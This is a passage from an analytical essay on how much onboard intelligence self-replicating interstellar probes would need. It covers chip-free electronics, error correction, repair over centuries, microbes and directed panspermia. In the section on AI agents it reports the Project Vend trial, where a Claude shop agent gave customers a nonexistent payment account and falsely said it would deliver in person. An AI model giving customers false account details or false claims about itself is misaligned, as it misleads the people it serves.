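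The 1980 estimates disagree on how much equipment making electronics takes. In NASA's table, electronics production accounts for a provisional 3 tonnes of the lunar seed. REPRO's seed has 165 tonnes of fabricators and assemblers, nearly all of them for electronics. The figures aren't directly comparable because REPRO's factory is much larger, and neither comes from a plant that anyone had built. Borgue and Hein found in 2020 that 3D printers for electronics were complex, weighed more than 100 kg and would be hard to copy, so their own small probe carries its chips from Earth.

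Ellery wants to avoid chip plants. He argues that a universal constructor needs two basic components, a motor to move things and a switch or amplifier to control them. If a 3D printer can make both from local materials, he thinks the other machines can be built too, because miners, refineries and assembly robots are different arrangements of motors. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* hypothesises that printing in plastic, metal, glass and ceramic is enough for universal construction.

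Ellery proposes vacuum tubes for the switches. A tube controls a current flowing between pieces of metal inside an evacuated glass or ceramic case. It needs only a handful of materials, including tungsten, nickel and glass, and can be made under much less strict conditions than a chip. If making a tube took 20 steps and each step ruined 1% of the tubes, about 82% would survive. The factory could test each tube and throw away the bad ones without finding out what went wrong.

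By 2022 Ellery had built part of this:

| Step | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Printing with several materials | Molten aluminium alloy deposited on silicone plastic | A finished printer that combines metal, plastic and milling |
| Motors | A working electric motor made mostly by 3D printing | Printed coils, and assembly without people |
| Electronics | Circuit designs for small neural networks | Printed vacuum tubes |
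| Self-assembly | Two hinged panels moved by a motor and printed gears | A robot module that can assemble others |
| Raw material | A list of materials and ways to extract them from asteroids | A supply of printer material made this way |

The printed motor is good evidence that a printer can make things more complicated than brackets, but weaker evidence that all the other parts can be made too. A refinery also needs acid-resistant seals, sensors that stay accurate and furnaces that survive their own heat. The vacuum tubes may also be hard to make. The space factory's designers chose to import the parts for klystrons, which are vacuum tubes, though klystrons are much more demanding than simple switches.

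Ellery's approach reduces the coordination needed by merging several of Freitas's 13 kinds of robot. For example, it uses one printing process for much of the fabrication and assembly, so there are fewer processes to check when something fails.

### What simple circuits cost

Vacuum tubes are far bigger than the transistors on a chip. If each tube weighs one gram, uses a tenth of a watt and stores one bit, storing the 16 billion bits that NASA's seed needs to operate would take 16,000 tonnes of tubes and 1.6 gigawatts of power. That is 160 times the seed's mass and hundreds of times its power supply.

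The factory could store the bits in small magnetic rings instead, as many early computers did. At a milligram each, the rings would weigh 16 tonnes, which is more reasonable. But a machine that threaded one ring a second onto wires would take about 500 years.

Speed is a problem too. Suppose a modern chip that performs a trillion operations a second takes one minute to diagnose a fault in a refinery. A tube computer that performs 100,000 operations a second would take 19 years to do the same work, longer than a probe at Barnard's Star would wait for an answer from Earth.

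Ellery proposes reducing the bulk of tubes with analogue neural networks, whose circuits calculate directly with varying voltages instead of in many digital steps. In theory, such networks can compute anything a digital computer can, but that doesn't guarantee they would be small. A network with 1,000 connections would be small enough to build and could probably steer an arm or regulate a furnace. At one gram per connection, a network with a billion connections would weigh 1,000 tonnes.

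Simple circuits therefore suit feedback control much better than planning and diagnosis. A factory could use vacuum tubes in its ordinary machines and save a few chip-based computers for the harder problems. It could bring those computers with it for a limited number of generations, but then it would have to build a chip plant, perhaps with tube-controlled machines working for decades. A probe can't easily avoid making chips altogether unless its planning programs are small or it can wait a very long time for answers.

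### Machines that have copied some of their parts

NASA's team proposed four stages for developing a replicator. In the first, a robot builds another robot from ready-made parts. In the second, it also builds other useful things. In the third, it gets only metal bars, sheets and other stock, and has to make its parts and the machines that make them. In the fourth, it gets only rock and soil.

*Realization* details a first stage in which a robot arm collects circuit cards and arm joints from a store and assembles a second robot. The first robot copies its software onto a disk, inserts the disk into the second and presses the start button. The second robot then has to build a third, to show that it inherited the ability to copy itself. The team expected even this to take about five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars, mostly because existing robots weren't designed for other robots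 to assemble. They recommended bolts instead of glue or welds, for example, so that the robots could also take each other apart. Better-designed parts can reduce the skill that assembly requires.

Most machines that have copied themselves are at this first stage. In the late 1950s, researchers built simple devices that could replicate in very specialized surroundings. One, made by Penrose, had four kinds of component that followed tracks and joined together. Borgue and Hein note that later self-replicating robots also used prefabricated parts.

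The RepRap, a 3D printer, partly reaches the third stage. It can make many of its own plastic parts from stock, but a person still supplies the motors and electronics and assembles the copy. It is therefore good at copying the parts that need the least precision, and it doesn't have to diagnose the fault when a motor fails.

*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) predicts that most of the remaining technical progress for a self-sustaining space industry will come in robotics and 3D printing. That fits the record of these machines, which have shown that robots can assemble parts and print some of them, but not that they can make every part from rock.

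### What automated factories still need people for

Factories can make a much wider range of complicated parts than these machines. In the 1970s, a computer-controlled system at the American company Ingersoll-Rand could make about 500 different parts. It needed three operators and a supervisor on each shift, while manual work would have needed about 30 operators. In 1980, the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned a factory where robots would make other robots and about 100 people would supervise.

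In 2025 and 2026, some factories can run overnight or over a weekend with nobody on the floor, and large chip plants move most of their silicon wafers between machines automatically. Technicians still replace worn tools, clear unusual jams and repair the robots. Engineers choose and install the equipment and adjust each new process, and it can take them months to get the plant producing enough good parts.

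AI agents can help with some of this work by writing programs for robots, searching sensor records and suggesting causes for a fault. Engineers can also test a production line in simulation before they build it. But if the fault comes from a loose bracket under a conveyor, a person or robot still has to reach the bracket and notice that it moves. A line that robots and AI agents had installed, adjusted and repaired without human help would be much stronger evidence that a probe could build a copy of itself than a line that runs unattended after people have set it up.

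The number of people in a factory isn't a reliable measure of what machines can't do. A company may employ a technician for a rare job because a special robot would cost more. Some of the technician's work also requires dexterity rather than difficult judgement, and a factory designed for robots could make that work easier. But even a factory with almost no people in it gets replacement parts and metal of a known composition from outside. In that respect it's closer to von Neumann's reservoir of parts than to a mine on another moon.

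### Starting a process on unfamiliar ore

Running a process that already works usually takes much less judgement than getting it to work for the first time.

| Job | Once the process works | First time on unfamiliar ore |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | Hold temperature and acid strength steady (level 2) | Find out where the missing metal is going (level 3) |
| Making parts | Follow a stored design and correct the size (levels 1 and 2) | Choose new settings for metal with unusual impurities (level 3) |
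| Making electronics | Repeat the recipe and reject faulty devices (levels 1 and 2) | Trace a fault to one of many steps or materials (level 3) |
| Assembly | Join the parts in a stored order and adjust the grip (levels 1 and 2) | Work out how to fit a part that had to be thicker (level 3) |

The jobs in the last column reach level 4 if no process in the library works.

Unfamiliar ore could cause trouble for NASA's refinery, which uses hydrofluoric acid to separate useful elements from lunar soil and must recover the fluorine to make more acid. The soil contains 174 grams of fluorine per tonne. If the refinery extracts 93% of this, as the team assumed for every element, it gains about 162 grams per tonne. If it loses more than that for each tonne it processes, it gradually runs out of acid.

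The same tonne of soil contains about 79 kg of calcium, which forms a stable compound with fluorine. If the acid reacted with all the calcium, the compound would contain about 75 kg of fluorine. The refinery would have to recover 99.8% of that fluorine to keep its stock of acid from shrinking.

A designer who knows the soil can plan for this. But the ore on another moon might contain a mineral that holds fluorine in a compound the usual recovery step doesn't break down. The refinery might then produce good metal for months while its acid slowly runs out. The probe could detect the falling stock with a stored rule. Finding the mineral responsible is a level 3 task, but if the library has no recovery process for it, the probe has to find different ore or invent a process.

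The probe may be able to do some of this by trial and error. If the recovery step has three settings and each can take five values, the probe could test all 125 combinations in about four months, at one small batch a day. The sender could store that procedure without knowing which ore the probe would find. With ten settings, testing all of the almost 10 million combinations would take about 27,000 years, so the probe would need a good enough model of the chemistry to decide which tests to skip.

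## How much judgement does repair take over centuries?

A refinery that works at first may not keep working for 500 years. Seals harden, bearings wear down, cosmic rays flip bits in the computers' memory, and the repair robots wear out too. The probe has to do three jobs that need very different amounts of intelligence: keep its instructions intact, repair the faults its designers expected, and find the cause of faults they didn't expect.

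### Outvoting errors in the plans

REPRO's plans take up about 9 × 10^12 bits, and the seed carries six copies. In Freitas's design, the factory's computers read two copies at once when they need part of the plans. If the copies differ at a bit, the computers read a third and use the majority value. An error gets through only if the same bit is wrong in at least two of the three copies.

Suppose each bit has a probability p of being wrong, independently in each copy. Three different pairs of copies could be wrong together, so the number of wrong bits that get through is about

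3p² × 9.06 × 10^12.

| Errors in each copy | Wrong bits in a single copy | Wrong bits after a vote of three | Wrong bits after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per million bits | 9 million | 27 | 0.00009 |
| One per hundred million bits | 91,000 | 0.003 | Practically none |

At the higher error rate, the first copy would start with 27 wrong bits, and each later generation would add about 27 more. After the roughly 7,500 flights needed to reach the far side of the galaxy, the total would be about 200,000. A vote of five would reduce it to less than one.

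Voting more often also helps. Suppose one bit in a million goes wrong every 1,000 years. If the computers vote every ten years and write clean copies, errors have a hundredth of the time to build up, and each vote leaves a ten-thousandth as many wrong bits. A hundred votes would then leave about 0.27 wrong bits in total, compared with 27 from a single vote after 1,000 years. The factory would need a supply of blank or erasable memory, but it would have plenty of time, since copying the full plans takes about 250 hours at the speed Freitas assumed.

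Error-correcting codes do a similar job with much less memory. A common one adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. If one bit goes wrong, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the computer flips it back.

Both methods can fail if the copies share a cause of error, such as a faulty machine that writes the same mistake into all of them. A checksum that the sender computed before launch would catch most of these errors. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to make any altered probe stillborn. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) compares such safeguards to the way cells destroy themselves when they can't repair their DNA, a process that sometimes fails and can lead to cancer. But a probe can have many more layers of checking than a cell,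 and all of them are level 1, so keeping the plans intact takes spare copies and routine checks but hardly any judgement.

### Could the probes evolve?

Any errors that get through could in theory let the probes evolve. Freitas expected the probes with the most accurate copying and the most reliable verifiers to leave the most descendants. Using a mutation rate of about one in a million, typical of genes, he estimated that significant evolution would take at least a million generations, or a billion years. He estimated that exploring the whole galaxy would take about 10 million years, so the first waves of probes would hardly change.

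He thought evolution could be much faster if two probes landed on the same moon and combined their plans, as in sexual reproduction. It might then take only 1,000 to 10,000 generations, or 1 to 10 million years.

These figures are rough because a probe's mutation rate depends on its designers and could be far lower than a gene's. The error-correcting codes in Ellery's *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022) are meant to prevent evolution altogether. Ellery had also studied kill switches that cut off a replicator's supplies, but these depend on a central supplier and wouldn't work on an interstellar probe.

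Evolution can't make up for a lack of intelligence either if it is this slow or the sender prevents it. If a probe meets an ore it can't refine, its descendants won't evolve a way to refine it in time to help.

### Errors that the plans don't contain

Even with perfect plans, a probe can build an imperfect copy. In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, Kowald (2015) argues that hardware flaws could stop probes from spreading. Kowald, who works on ageing, takes the idea from cells. Ribosomes make the proteins in new ribosomes, so a faulty ribosome can produce even worse ones. In mathematical models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a steady level if the ribosomes are accurate enough, as they normally are in living cells. Below that accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

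In Kowald's toy model, each probe works 95% as well as its parent. The worse a probe works, the longer it takes to replicate, and at 10% of the original performance it can't replicate. The probes reach that point after 45 generations, since 0.95^45 is about 0.1. If stars are 5 light-years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light-years from home. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but need another 114,000 years for the next 100.

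*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that error-correcting codes rule out such a catastrophe. But the errors Kowald describes build up "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers, so these codes wouldn't prevent them. The paper's other proposal, to maintain manufacturing quality through precise measurement and calibration, is a better reply.

How well this works depends on how much of a parent's flaws its offspring inherit. If d is the share of the original performance that a probe has lost, Kowald's model is equivalent to

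d(next) = 0.05 + 0.95d.

Each generation loses 5% through new flaws and inherits 95% of its parent's loss. If calibration cuts the inherited part to 50%, the equation for the loss d becomes d(next) = 0.05 + 0.5d, and d settles at 0.1. The probes keep working at 90% of the original performance indefinitely. By Kowald's formula, each replication would take about 530 years instead of the 500 he starts with.

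A factory could probably reduce the inherited part this far. A worn lathe may cut a bad screw, but the factory can measure the screw and reject it. Errors could still add up over generations if each ruler were a copy of the parent's ruler. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning about inherited information that "bypasses the manufacturing instruction streams" in this way. The probe can avoid this by taking its unit of length from nature, for instance from the wavelength of light that a certain kind of atom emits, which is the same at every star.

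The probe can also make some precise tools with imprecise ones. If a machine grinds three metal plates against each other in every pairing until all the pairs match, the plates must be flat, because no other shape fits in every pair. Machinists have used this method for a long time, and it needs only a stored procedure and some feedback.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would want to, because greater precision makes the probe bigger and slower to replicate. In his view, builders who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars. This is a reasonable guess about mortal builders with limited budgets, but an AI that never dies and wants material from distant stars has good reason to accept a bigger probe that replicates more slowly.

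### Repair robots

Daedalus was to carry two five-tonne repair robots called wardens. Grant, who designed the repair system, wanted 99.99% of the ship's components to survive until the end of the mission. Centauri Dreams compares this with an Apollo mission that had only two defects, a survival rate of 99.9999%, which implies about 2 million components. A ship with that many could meet Grant's target and still end its flight with 200 broken.

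Replacing failed parts with stored spares would have required up to 739 tonnes of extra mass, more than the ship's whole payload. If the wardens repaired parts and reused them, about 20 tonnes of spares would be enough. But repair takes more judgement, because a warden replacing a pump only has to know which pump has failed, while a warden repairing it also has to find the crack or blockage inside.

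A replicator can make its own spares, so it could replace many parts that Daedalus would have had to repair. For example, it could melt down a faulty pump and make a new one without diagnosing the fault.

A factory can only replace so much, though. Freitas allowed for 154,000 tonnes of repair shops and spares over 500 years, or about 308 tonnes a year, a rate he took from Daedalus. Replacing the whole factory once at that rate would take about 1,100 years. His allowance looks optimistic, since he expected an aerostat to last only 19 years and planned to build 560 of them to keep 21 working.

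Suppose the factory's other machines last 30 years, the longest working life he gives for industrial plants. Replacing them all on that schedule would take about 6,000 tonnes of new machinery a year, but the whole factory can make only about 4,600, so it would wear out faster than it could rebuild itself. If only a tenth of each machine wears out in that time, mainly bearings, seals and cutting edges, the factory needs about 600 tonnes of parts a year, which is manageable.

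The wardens therefore have to replace worn parts within machines instead of whole machines. For known faults, most of this work is level 1 or 2. A warden can change a seal on a fixed date, or a bearing when its vibration passes a stored limit.

Some repairs also need planning. Grant's plate, for example, mends a cracked beam but blocks the way to other parts. A computer with a three-dimensional model of the ship could detect this before the warden starts welding, by adding the plate to the model and checking whether the wardens can still reach every part on the service list. If they can't, it would try other plates and routes, so this kind of planning is mostly a long search.

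Side effects that don't show up in the ship's geometry are harder to foresee. The plate may also change how the beam vibrates or carries heat, and the computer can predict a problem only if its model covers vibration and heat. Grant wanted the wardens to act on their own but the main computer to be able to overrule them. That override helps only if the main computer has the better model.

Freitas also considered replacing the whole factory. He thought a factory with good error correction might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes before its accumulated defects became fatal. The last working probe could then land back at the same site and build a new factory, using the old one as scrap. Rebuilding removes many small faults without anyone having to identify them. It may take less intelligence than keeping a very old factory running, although any flaw in the original design will recur.

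### Faults that nobody planned for

Spacecraft already handle many faults by themselves. Their fault protection software checks for readings outside set limits and responds with a stored routine. It may switch to a backup unit or put the spacecraft into safe mode, which shuts down nonessential systems while the spacecraft waits for instructions.

In July 2023, a mistaken command turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth and cut off contact. Engineers got a command through in August with a very powerful transmission, but contact would have returned in October anyway, because the spacecraft is programmed to reset its antenna's direction several times a year. The scheduled reset is a level 1 remedy that works without detecting the fault.

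Voyager 1 had a harder problem in November 2023. It still carried out commands, but its data arrived as a meaningless repeating pattern. Engineers got it to transmit the memory of the computer that packages its data, found that about 3% of the memory was corrupt, and traced the fault to a single chip. No free space elsewhere was large enough for all the affected code, so they split the code up, stored the pieces in different places and adjusted them to work together. NASA received readable data about the spacecraft's condition again in April 2024.

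Signals to Voyager took only about 22.5 hours each way, so engineers could repair it from Earth, but a probe at another star would have to do this sort of work itself. The repair is fairly weak evidence that such work needs a human mind, because Voyager's computers date from the 1970s. Many modern computers can check their memory against a stored copy and avoid damaged sections automatically, so part of what took the engineers five months is now a level 1 routine.

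The two Voyagers are less than 50 years old, and nobody has run a complex machine for 1,000 years. *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that ageing materials are one of the two main limits on such probes, along with the difficulty of closing every production process. It also raises the question of whether any material could survive a flight of 10,000 years or more. Intelligence is only part of the problem, because a probe can't repair itself if its repair robots have decayed during the flight.

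A large factory will also develop faults too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a certain fault occurs in a warden once every 10,000 years on average. The chance of it occurring in either of the two wardens on Daedalus would have been about 1% over 50 years. In Freitas's factory, which has 7,700 wardens, it would occur about 385 times in 500 years. If the first case isn't fatal, the computers have to find the cause only once. They can then store the remedy, and the other 384 cases drop to level 1.

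Even the first diagnosis can be partly routine. If a signal passes through 1,000 modules in a row and comes out garbled, a test at the midpoint shows which half contains the fault, and ten such tests are enough to find the module. This works less well if the fault comes and goes, or if two modules work separately but not together.

Replacement also fails if the new part has the same flaw as the old one. Suppose the factory's seals last five years instead of 30 because the local raw material contains an impurity. The computers could make six times as many seals without finding out why they fail early. If that takes too much of the factory's output, the computers have to trace the impurity, a level 3 task. They may then have to invent a new seal material, a level 4 task.

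### How long can an AI agent work alone?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks agents can do. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". This means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

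The 16 hours is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can run. An agent might finish the task in one hour. A thermostat can run for decades, but each adjustment would take a person a few seconds.

A factory that works for 1,000 years could start a fresh copy of its agent from read-only memory for each repair and give it the maintenance records, so no agent would have to run for 1,000 years. This would keep the agent from drifting over the centuries, but the records and the factory could still drift. An unnoticed mistake in either would affect every later repair.

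This makes reliability more important than task length. Suppose 1,000 of the repairs would destroy the factory if done wrong. To have a 90% chance of surviving them all, the agent has to get each one right about 99.99% of the time. Agents do much better than 50% on tasks shorter than their limit, and most mistakes wouldn't destroy the factory, but METR's figure provides very little evidence about whether agents could reach that standard.

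Software is also relatively easy to work on without help, because a programming agent can often test a change within seconds and undo it if the test fails. An agent that chooses the wrong material for a seal may not find out for ten years, and by then the factory may contain thousands of those seals.

Tests that put an agent in charge of a real business are somewhat closer to running a factory. *Project Vend* describes a test in 2025 in which Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, while people filled the shelves. It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At one point it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. None of the decisions was very difficult, but the agent didn't reliably keep track of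 its costs or of the fact that it was an AI.

Later that year, newer models ran the shop mostly at a profit. They had better records and had to follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. So some of the improvement probably came from level 1 checks, which a factory could use too.

Not all of the shop's failures would carry over to a factory. Customers talked the agent into many of its worst discounts, and a factory on an empty moon has no customers. But people did all the physical work in the shop and could step in when something went wrong, and the trial lasted only a month, while REPRO's seed takes 500 years to grow. It would be much better evidence if an agent kept a real plant running, without human help, until most of the plant's original parts had worn out.

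## Can something copy itself across space without any intelligence?

For more than three billion years, bacteria have extracted raw materials, built and repaired their own parts, and copied themselves, all without planning. If chemistry alone can do this, a probe might need far less intelligence than a factory run by computers.

Armstrong and Sandberg use this idea to estimate how small a replicator could be. They assume humans will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature. Their examples of natural replicators include *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium with a mass of 5 × 10^-16 kg, seeds as light as a millionth of a gram, and acorns as light as about a gram. An acorn has no computer, but it grows into an oak, which they describe as a giant factory for more acorns. Freitas's 443-tonne seed weighs nearly 10^21 times as much as *E. coli*.

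In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson gives the example of the insects he scrapes off his windscreen, which are small flying machines that find resources and reproduce. But insects have brains (a fruit fly's has about 140,000 neurons), so they are evidence only that a little intelligence is enough. They also eat food made by other organisms. Algae and plants are better examples because they start from air, water, minerals and light.

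### How a cell does a probe's jobs

| Job | How a bacterium does it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Find material | Swims in short straight runs, which get longer when the food around it is getting richer | 2 |
| Mine | Takes in particular molecules through pumps and channels in its membrane | 1 or 2 |
| Refine | Uses enzymes, proteins that each speed up particular reactions | 1 |
| Make parts | Joins amino acids in the order given by a gene, and the chain folds into a working protein | 1 |
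| Assemble | Lets parts drift until they meet others that they fit | 1 |
| Control output | Makes less of a substance when it already has plenty | 2 |
| Repair | Cuts out damaged DNA and rebuilds it from the opposite strand | 1 |

Nothing described in this section uses more than feedback. Most cells weigh about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram, yet Church (2022), in *Picogram-Scale Interstellar Probes via Bioinspired Engineering*, points out that they copy themselves from simple chemicals, which no machine built so far can do. The fastest-growing algae double in 1.4 hours, whereas Freitas's factory would take 52 years. Church calculates that the descendants of one such algal cell could cover a planet the size of Earth in a layer one cell deep in 124 hours, if conditions were perfect everywhere and nothing ate them.

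The plans are short too. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, or 9.2 million bits, roughly a millionth of what Freitas allowed for his probe. A gene can be short because it only lists the order of the amino acids. The forces between the atoms and the surrounding water fold the chain, so the gene doesn't have to describe its shape.

Bacteria also survive with little ability to diagnose what is harming them, because they are so numerous. If a poison kills 99% of a colony, the survivors can replace the dead in fewer than seven doublings without identifying the poison.

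### What the comparison leaves out

Cells got their abilities through natural selection, which fitted them to their surroundings over billions of years, mostly by eliminating those that failed. This process can be very slow to produce something new. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) reports that bacteria had most of their molecular machinery by 2.9 billion years ago, but that the more complex cells that make up plants and animals took about another billion years to appear.

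Microbes also need a lot from their surroundings. Church lists ten elements that today's microbes need, including carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, and up to six more that they may need. They must also have liquid water, and the known ones multiply only between −20 and +122 °C, while some electronics work from about −270 to 700 °C.

Even ordinary rock contains very little of the nitrogen that life needs. By Gros's figures, nitrogen makes up 1.2% of the atoms in a human body but only 0.003% of those in Earth's crust. An organism with our composition that lived on rock alone would have to process at least 400 atoms of rock for each atom of its body. Life on Earth avoids this because some bacteria take nitrogen from the air.

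Armstrong and Sandberg go too far when they write that nature has solved these problems "quite well already", citing the ability of roots to extract all sorts of materials in all sorts of environments. Roots work in damp soil, usually with help from fungi and bacteria, and no known organism grows on bare rock in a vacuum, where liquid water boils away or freezes. A warm, pressurized tank would help, but then the probe would have to copy the tank too. Their own replicator has AI, and they expect it to use lasers and detailed knowledge of chemistry, so they aren't claiming that an organism could do the job alone.

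Organisms also can't foresee what their own waste will do. More than two billion years ago, microbes began releasing large quantities of oxygen, which removed the dissolved iron from the oceans. According to Gros, this ended nearly all the ways of living that depended on that iron, except in a few places. Hein and Baxter want a Founder probe to have simulation and reasoning so that it can check whether its planned changes to a planet will work. A microbe can't check, and may die from the changes it makes. A sender who wants life of any kind may accept that risk, but not one who needs a particular factory to keep running.

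Finally, no organism except humans builds launchers or chooses which star to aim for. Before anyone had rockets, some scientists suggested that life might spread between stars without either, as spores pushed by starlight or inside meteorites. Crick and Orgel (1973), in *Directed Panspermia*, thought both unlikely. Radiation would probably kill the spores, and by an estimate they cited, no meteorite from another planetary system has ever reached the ground on Earth. Astronomers have since seen a few interstellar objects pass through the Solar System, so that estimate may be too low, but nobody has found one that carried life.

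### Microbes that mine

Microbes already do some industrial mining. *Integrating resource utilization and bioregenerative life support systems for sustainable space exploration* puts their share at 20–25% of the world's copper and 5% of its gold. Some get their energy from iron and sulphur compounds in crushed ore, producing acid and a form of iron that dissolve the copper minerals. *Microbial applications for sustainable space exploration beyond low Earth orbit* describes others that release organic acids or compounds that bind to metals. But the microbes do only one step, while people choose and crush the ore, keep it wet and recover the metal from the liquid.

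Experiments on the International Space Station have tested whether this works in low gravity. *Space station biomining experiment demonstrates rare earth element extraction in microgravity* (Cockell, Santomartino and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 experiment that grew three species of bacteria on basalt, a volcanic rock common on the Moon and Mars, to extract rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Liquid containing one species, *Sphingomonas desiccabilis*, had up to about four times as much of these metals as sterile liquid did. But that species released only about 0.02–0.12% of the rare earths in the rock, and its advantage over sterile liquid wasn't statistically significant in microgravity. A second species made no clear difference, and the third, *Bacillus subtilis*, mostly reduced the yield.

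*Microbially-Enhanced Vanadium Mining and Bioremediation Under Micro- and Mars Gravity* reports that *B. subtilis* increased the yield of another metal, vanadium, in the same experiment. Gravity seems to matter less than the choice of microbe, at least for growth. *No Effect of Microgravity and Simulated Mars Gravity* reports that all three species reached similar numbers at every gravity level tested.

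A later experiment used crushed meteorite, which is closer to what a probe would find on an asteroid. *Microbial biomining from asteroidal material onboard the international space station* (Santomartino, Rodriguez Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that after 19 days in orbit, a fungus had released an average of about 12% of the palladium in the rock, 5.5 times as much as sterile liquid had. But there were few samples and they varied widely, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. On Earth, sterile liquid extracted about 30% of the palladium, and adding microbes reduced the yield. *S. desiccabilis*, which had helped to extract vanadium from basalt, released less vanadium from the meteorite than sterile liquid did.

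These results are fairly good evidence that microbes can work on rock from space, but poor evidence that one microbe can mine whatever a probe finds. According to *The smallest space miners*, someone has to decide before mining starts which elements the project needs, where to find them and which method suits them. That method may not involve microbes. For a probe, these decisions are level 3 planning. The sender could reduce this to level 1 by packing many species and a routine that tries each one on the local rock.

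The microbes in orbit also had a comfortable temperature of 20 °C and ready-made food, including yeast extract, sugar and starch. Based on Santomartino and colleagues' figures, each sample had about 7 milligrams of this food, and the fungus extracted roughly 0.2 billionths of a gram of palladium. The copper-mining bacteria don't need sugar, but they need water and usually oxygen. *Potential of Acidithiobacillus ferrooxidans to Grow on and Bioleach Metals* suggests saving weight by carrying a small quantity of microbes and letting them multiply in a bioreactor at the destination.

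### Sending microbes on purpose

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed that an alien civilization might have sent life to Earth deliberately, an idea known as directed panspermia. To show that this was possible, they sketched an uncrewed ship that humans might one day build. It would carry 1,000 kg of microbes, divided into 10 or 100 samples with different but simple needs. At a hundredth of the speed of light, such ships could reach several thousand stars within 10,000 years.

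Crick and Orgel argued that microbes can always travel further than mice, people or elaborate instruments. Many planets will suit microbes but not larger organisms. Microbes can also survive long cold storage and then sudden warming without special equipment. They are so small that a ship can carry vast numbers and lose nearly all of them.

The ship needs very little intelligence. It has to home in on a star, slow down and release packets that survive entry into an atmosphere and dissolve in an ocean. It can use feedback to steer towards the star and follow a stored sequence to release the packets. Crick and Orgel thought the hardest problem was making components that last for thousands or millions of years. *SETI in vivo* (2017) suggests making the aiming easier by sending the microbes to a star-forming region, a cloud that will collapse into hundreds or thousands of stars with planets.

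The sender therefore does nearly all the thinking once, before launch. But nothing at the destination copies the ship. The microbes spread over one planet and go no further unless a species evolves that can build another ship. *SETI in vivo* raises the possibility that this might happen on some of the seeded planets. Evolving such a species took about 4 billion years on Earth, as long as 4 million of Freitas's replication cycles, and the species would have to be intelligent to build the ship. Directed panspermia is thus a good example of spreading with hardly any intelligence on board, but not of a spacecraft copying itself without intelligence.

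Ornstein compared this scheme with Tipler's machines in 1982, because both replace human colonists with something easier to send. He shared Tipler's doubts about alien civilizations and didn't present the comparison as an objection. His own argument was that evolution on Earth could easily have produced inventions that exist nowhere else, perhaps including intelligence. If he is right about intelligence, almost none of the seeded planets would ever launch a second ship.

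A sender could avoid this problem by launching every ship from home, so that no ship would need to copy itself. Sending one ship to each of the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars would take 250 billion tonnes of microbes, about the mass of an asteroid 6 km across, plus much more mass for the ships and fuel.

Later proposals differ on how much to leave to the probe. In Gros's Genesis project, a robotic craft investigates a planet and then makes suitable microbes in an on-board gene laboratory. Church asks why the craft wouldn't simply bring a diverse set of microbes, and expects the laboratory to weigh far more than a gram. With a diverse set, the microbes that suit the planet multiply and the rest die, so the craft doesn't have to understand the planet. The laboratory is useful mainly when none of the stored microbes would survive. The craft then has to work out what to change in them, which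 could be a level 4 task.

Church proposes sending living cells on tiny sails, with each probe weighing between a picogram and a nanogram. He estimates that a trillion nanogram probes might cost less than a thousand gram-sized ones. Each would hit two dust grains on average, so only about 13% would arrive without a hit, and few of those would land in open water. The survivors would multiply and send data home as flashes of light. People on Earth could use the data to improve the next probes, so the cells wouldn't have to learn from the failures themselves.

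### Molecular assemblers

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build things by joining molecules in chosen positions. It lies between a cell and a factory, because engineers would design it for its environment instead of relying on evolution. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a self-copying hydrocarbon design by Merkle and Freitas with a mass of 3.91 × 10^-18 kg. Even if something like a cell membrane made it ten times heavier, it would have less than a tenth of the mass of *E. coli*.

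An assembler might need almost no intelligence if it received its instructions from an outside computer, which Merkle proposed sending as pressure waves in the surrounding liquid. But at another star, something would have to run that computer, supply the liquid and fill it with the right molecules. Like von Neumann's machine in its reservoir of parts, the assembler would depend on materials supplied to it, and other machines would still have to do the mining and refining.

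In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg wrote that no engineering pathway led to an assembler this small, and they used it only as a lower limit. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler that copies itself. Chemists have made simpler molecular machines. In 2017, a University of Manchester group reported one that moves a molecule between two reactive sites and can make any of four related products, but chemists have to add the ingredients in the right order.

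Modified cells are much closer to working. Church notes that as few as four genes can make a radiation-sensitive species about 100,000 times more resistant, and that machine learning has greatly improved the design of proteins that bind to particular molecules. Designers can therefore prepare a cell for conditions its ancestors never met, as long as they know those conditions in advance.

### When is intelligence worth carrying?

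The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment, meaning a varied one. An organism gains from telling two conditions apart only if they call for different responses and it can detect which one it is in.

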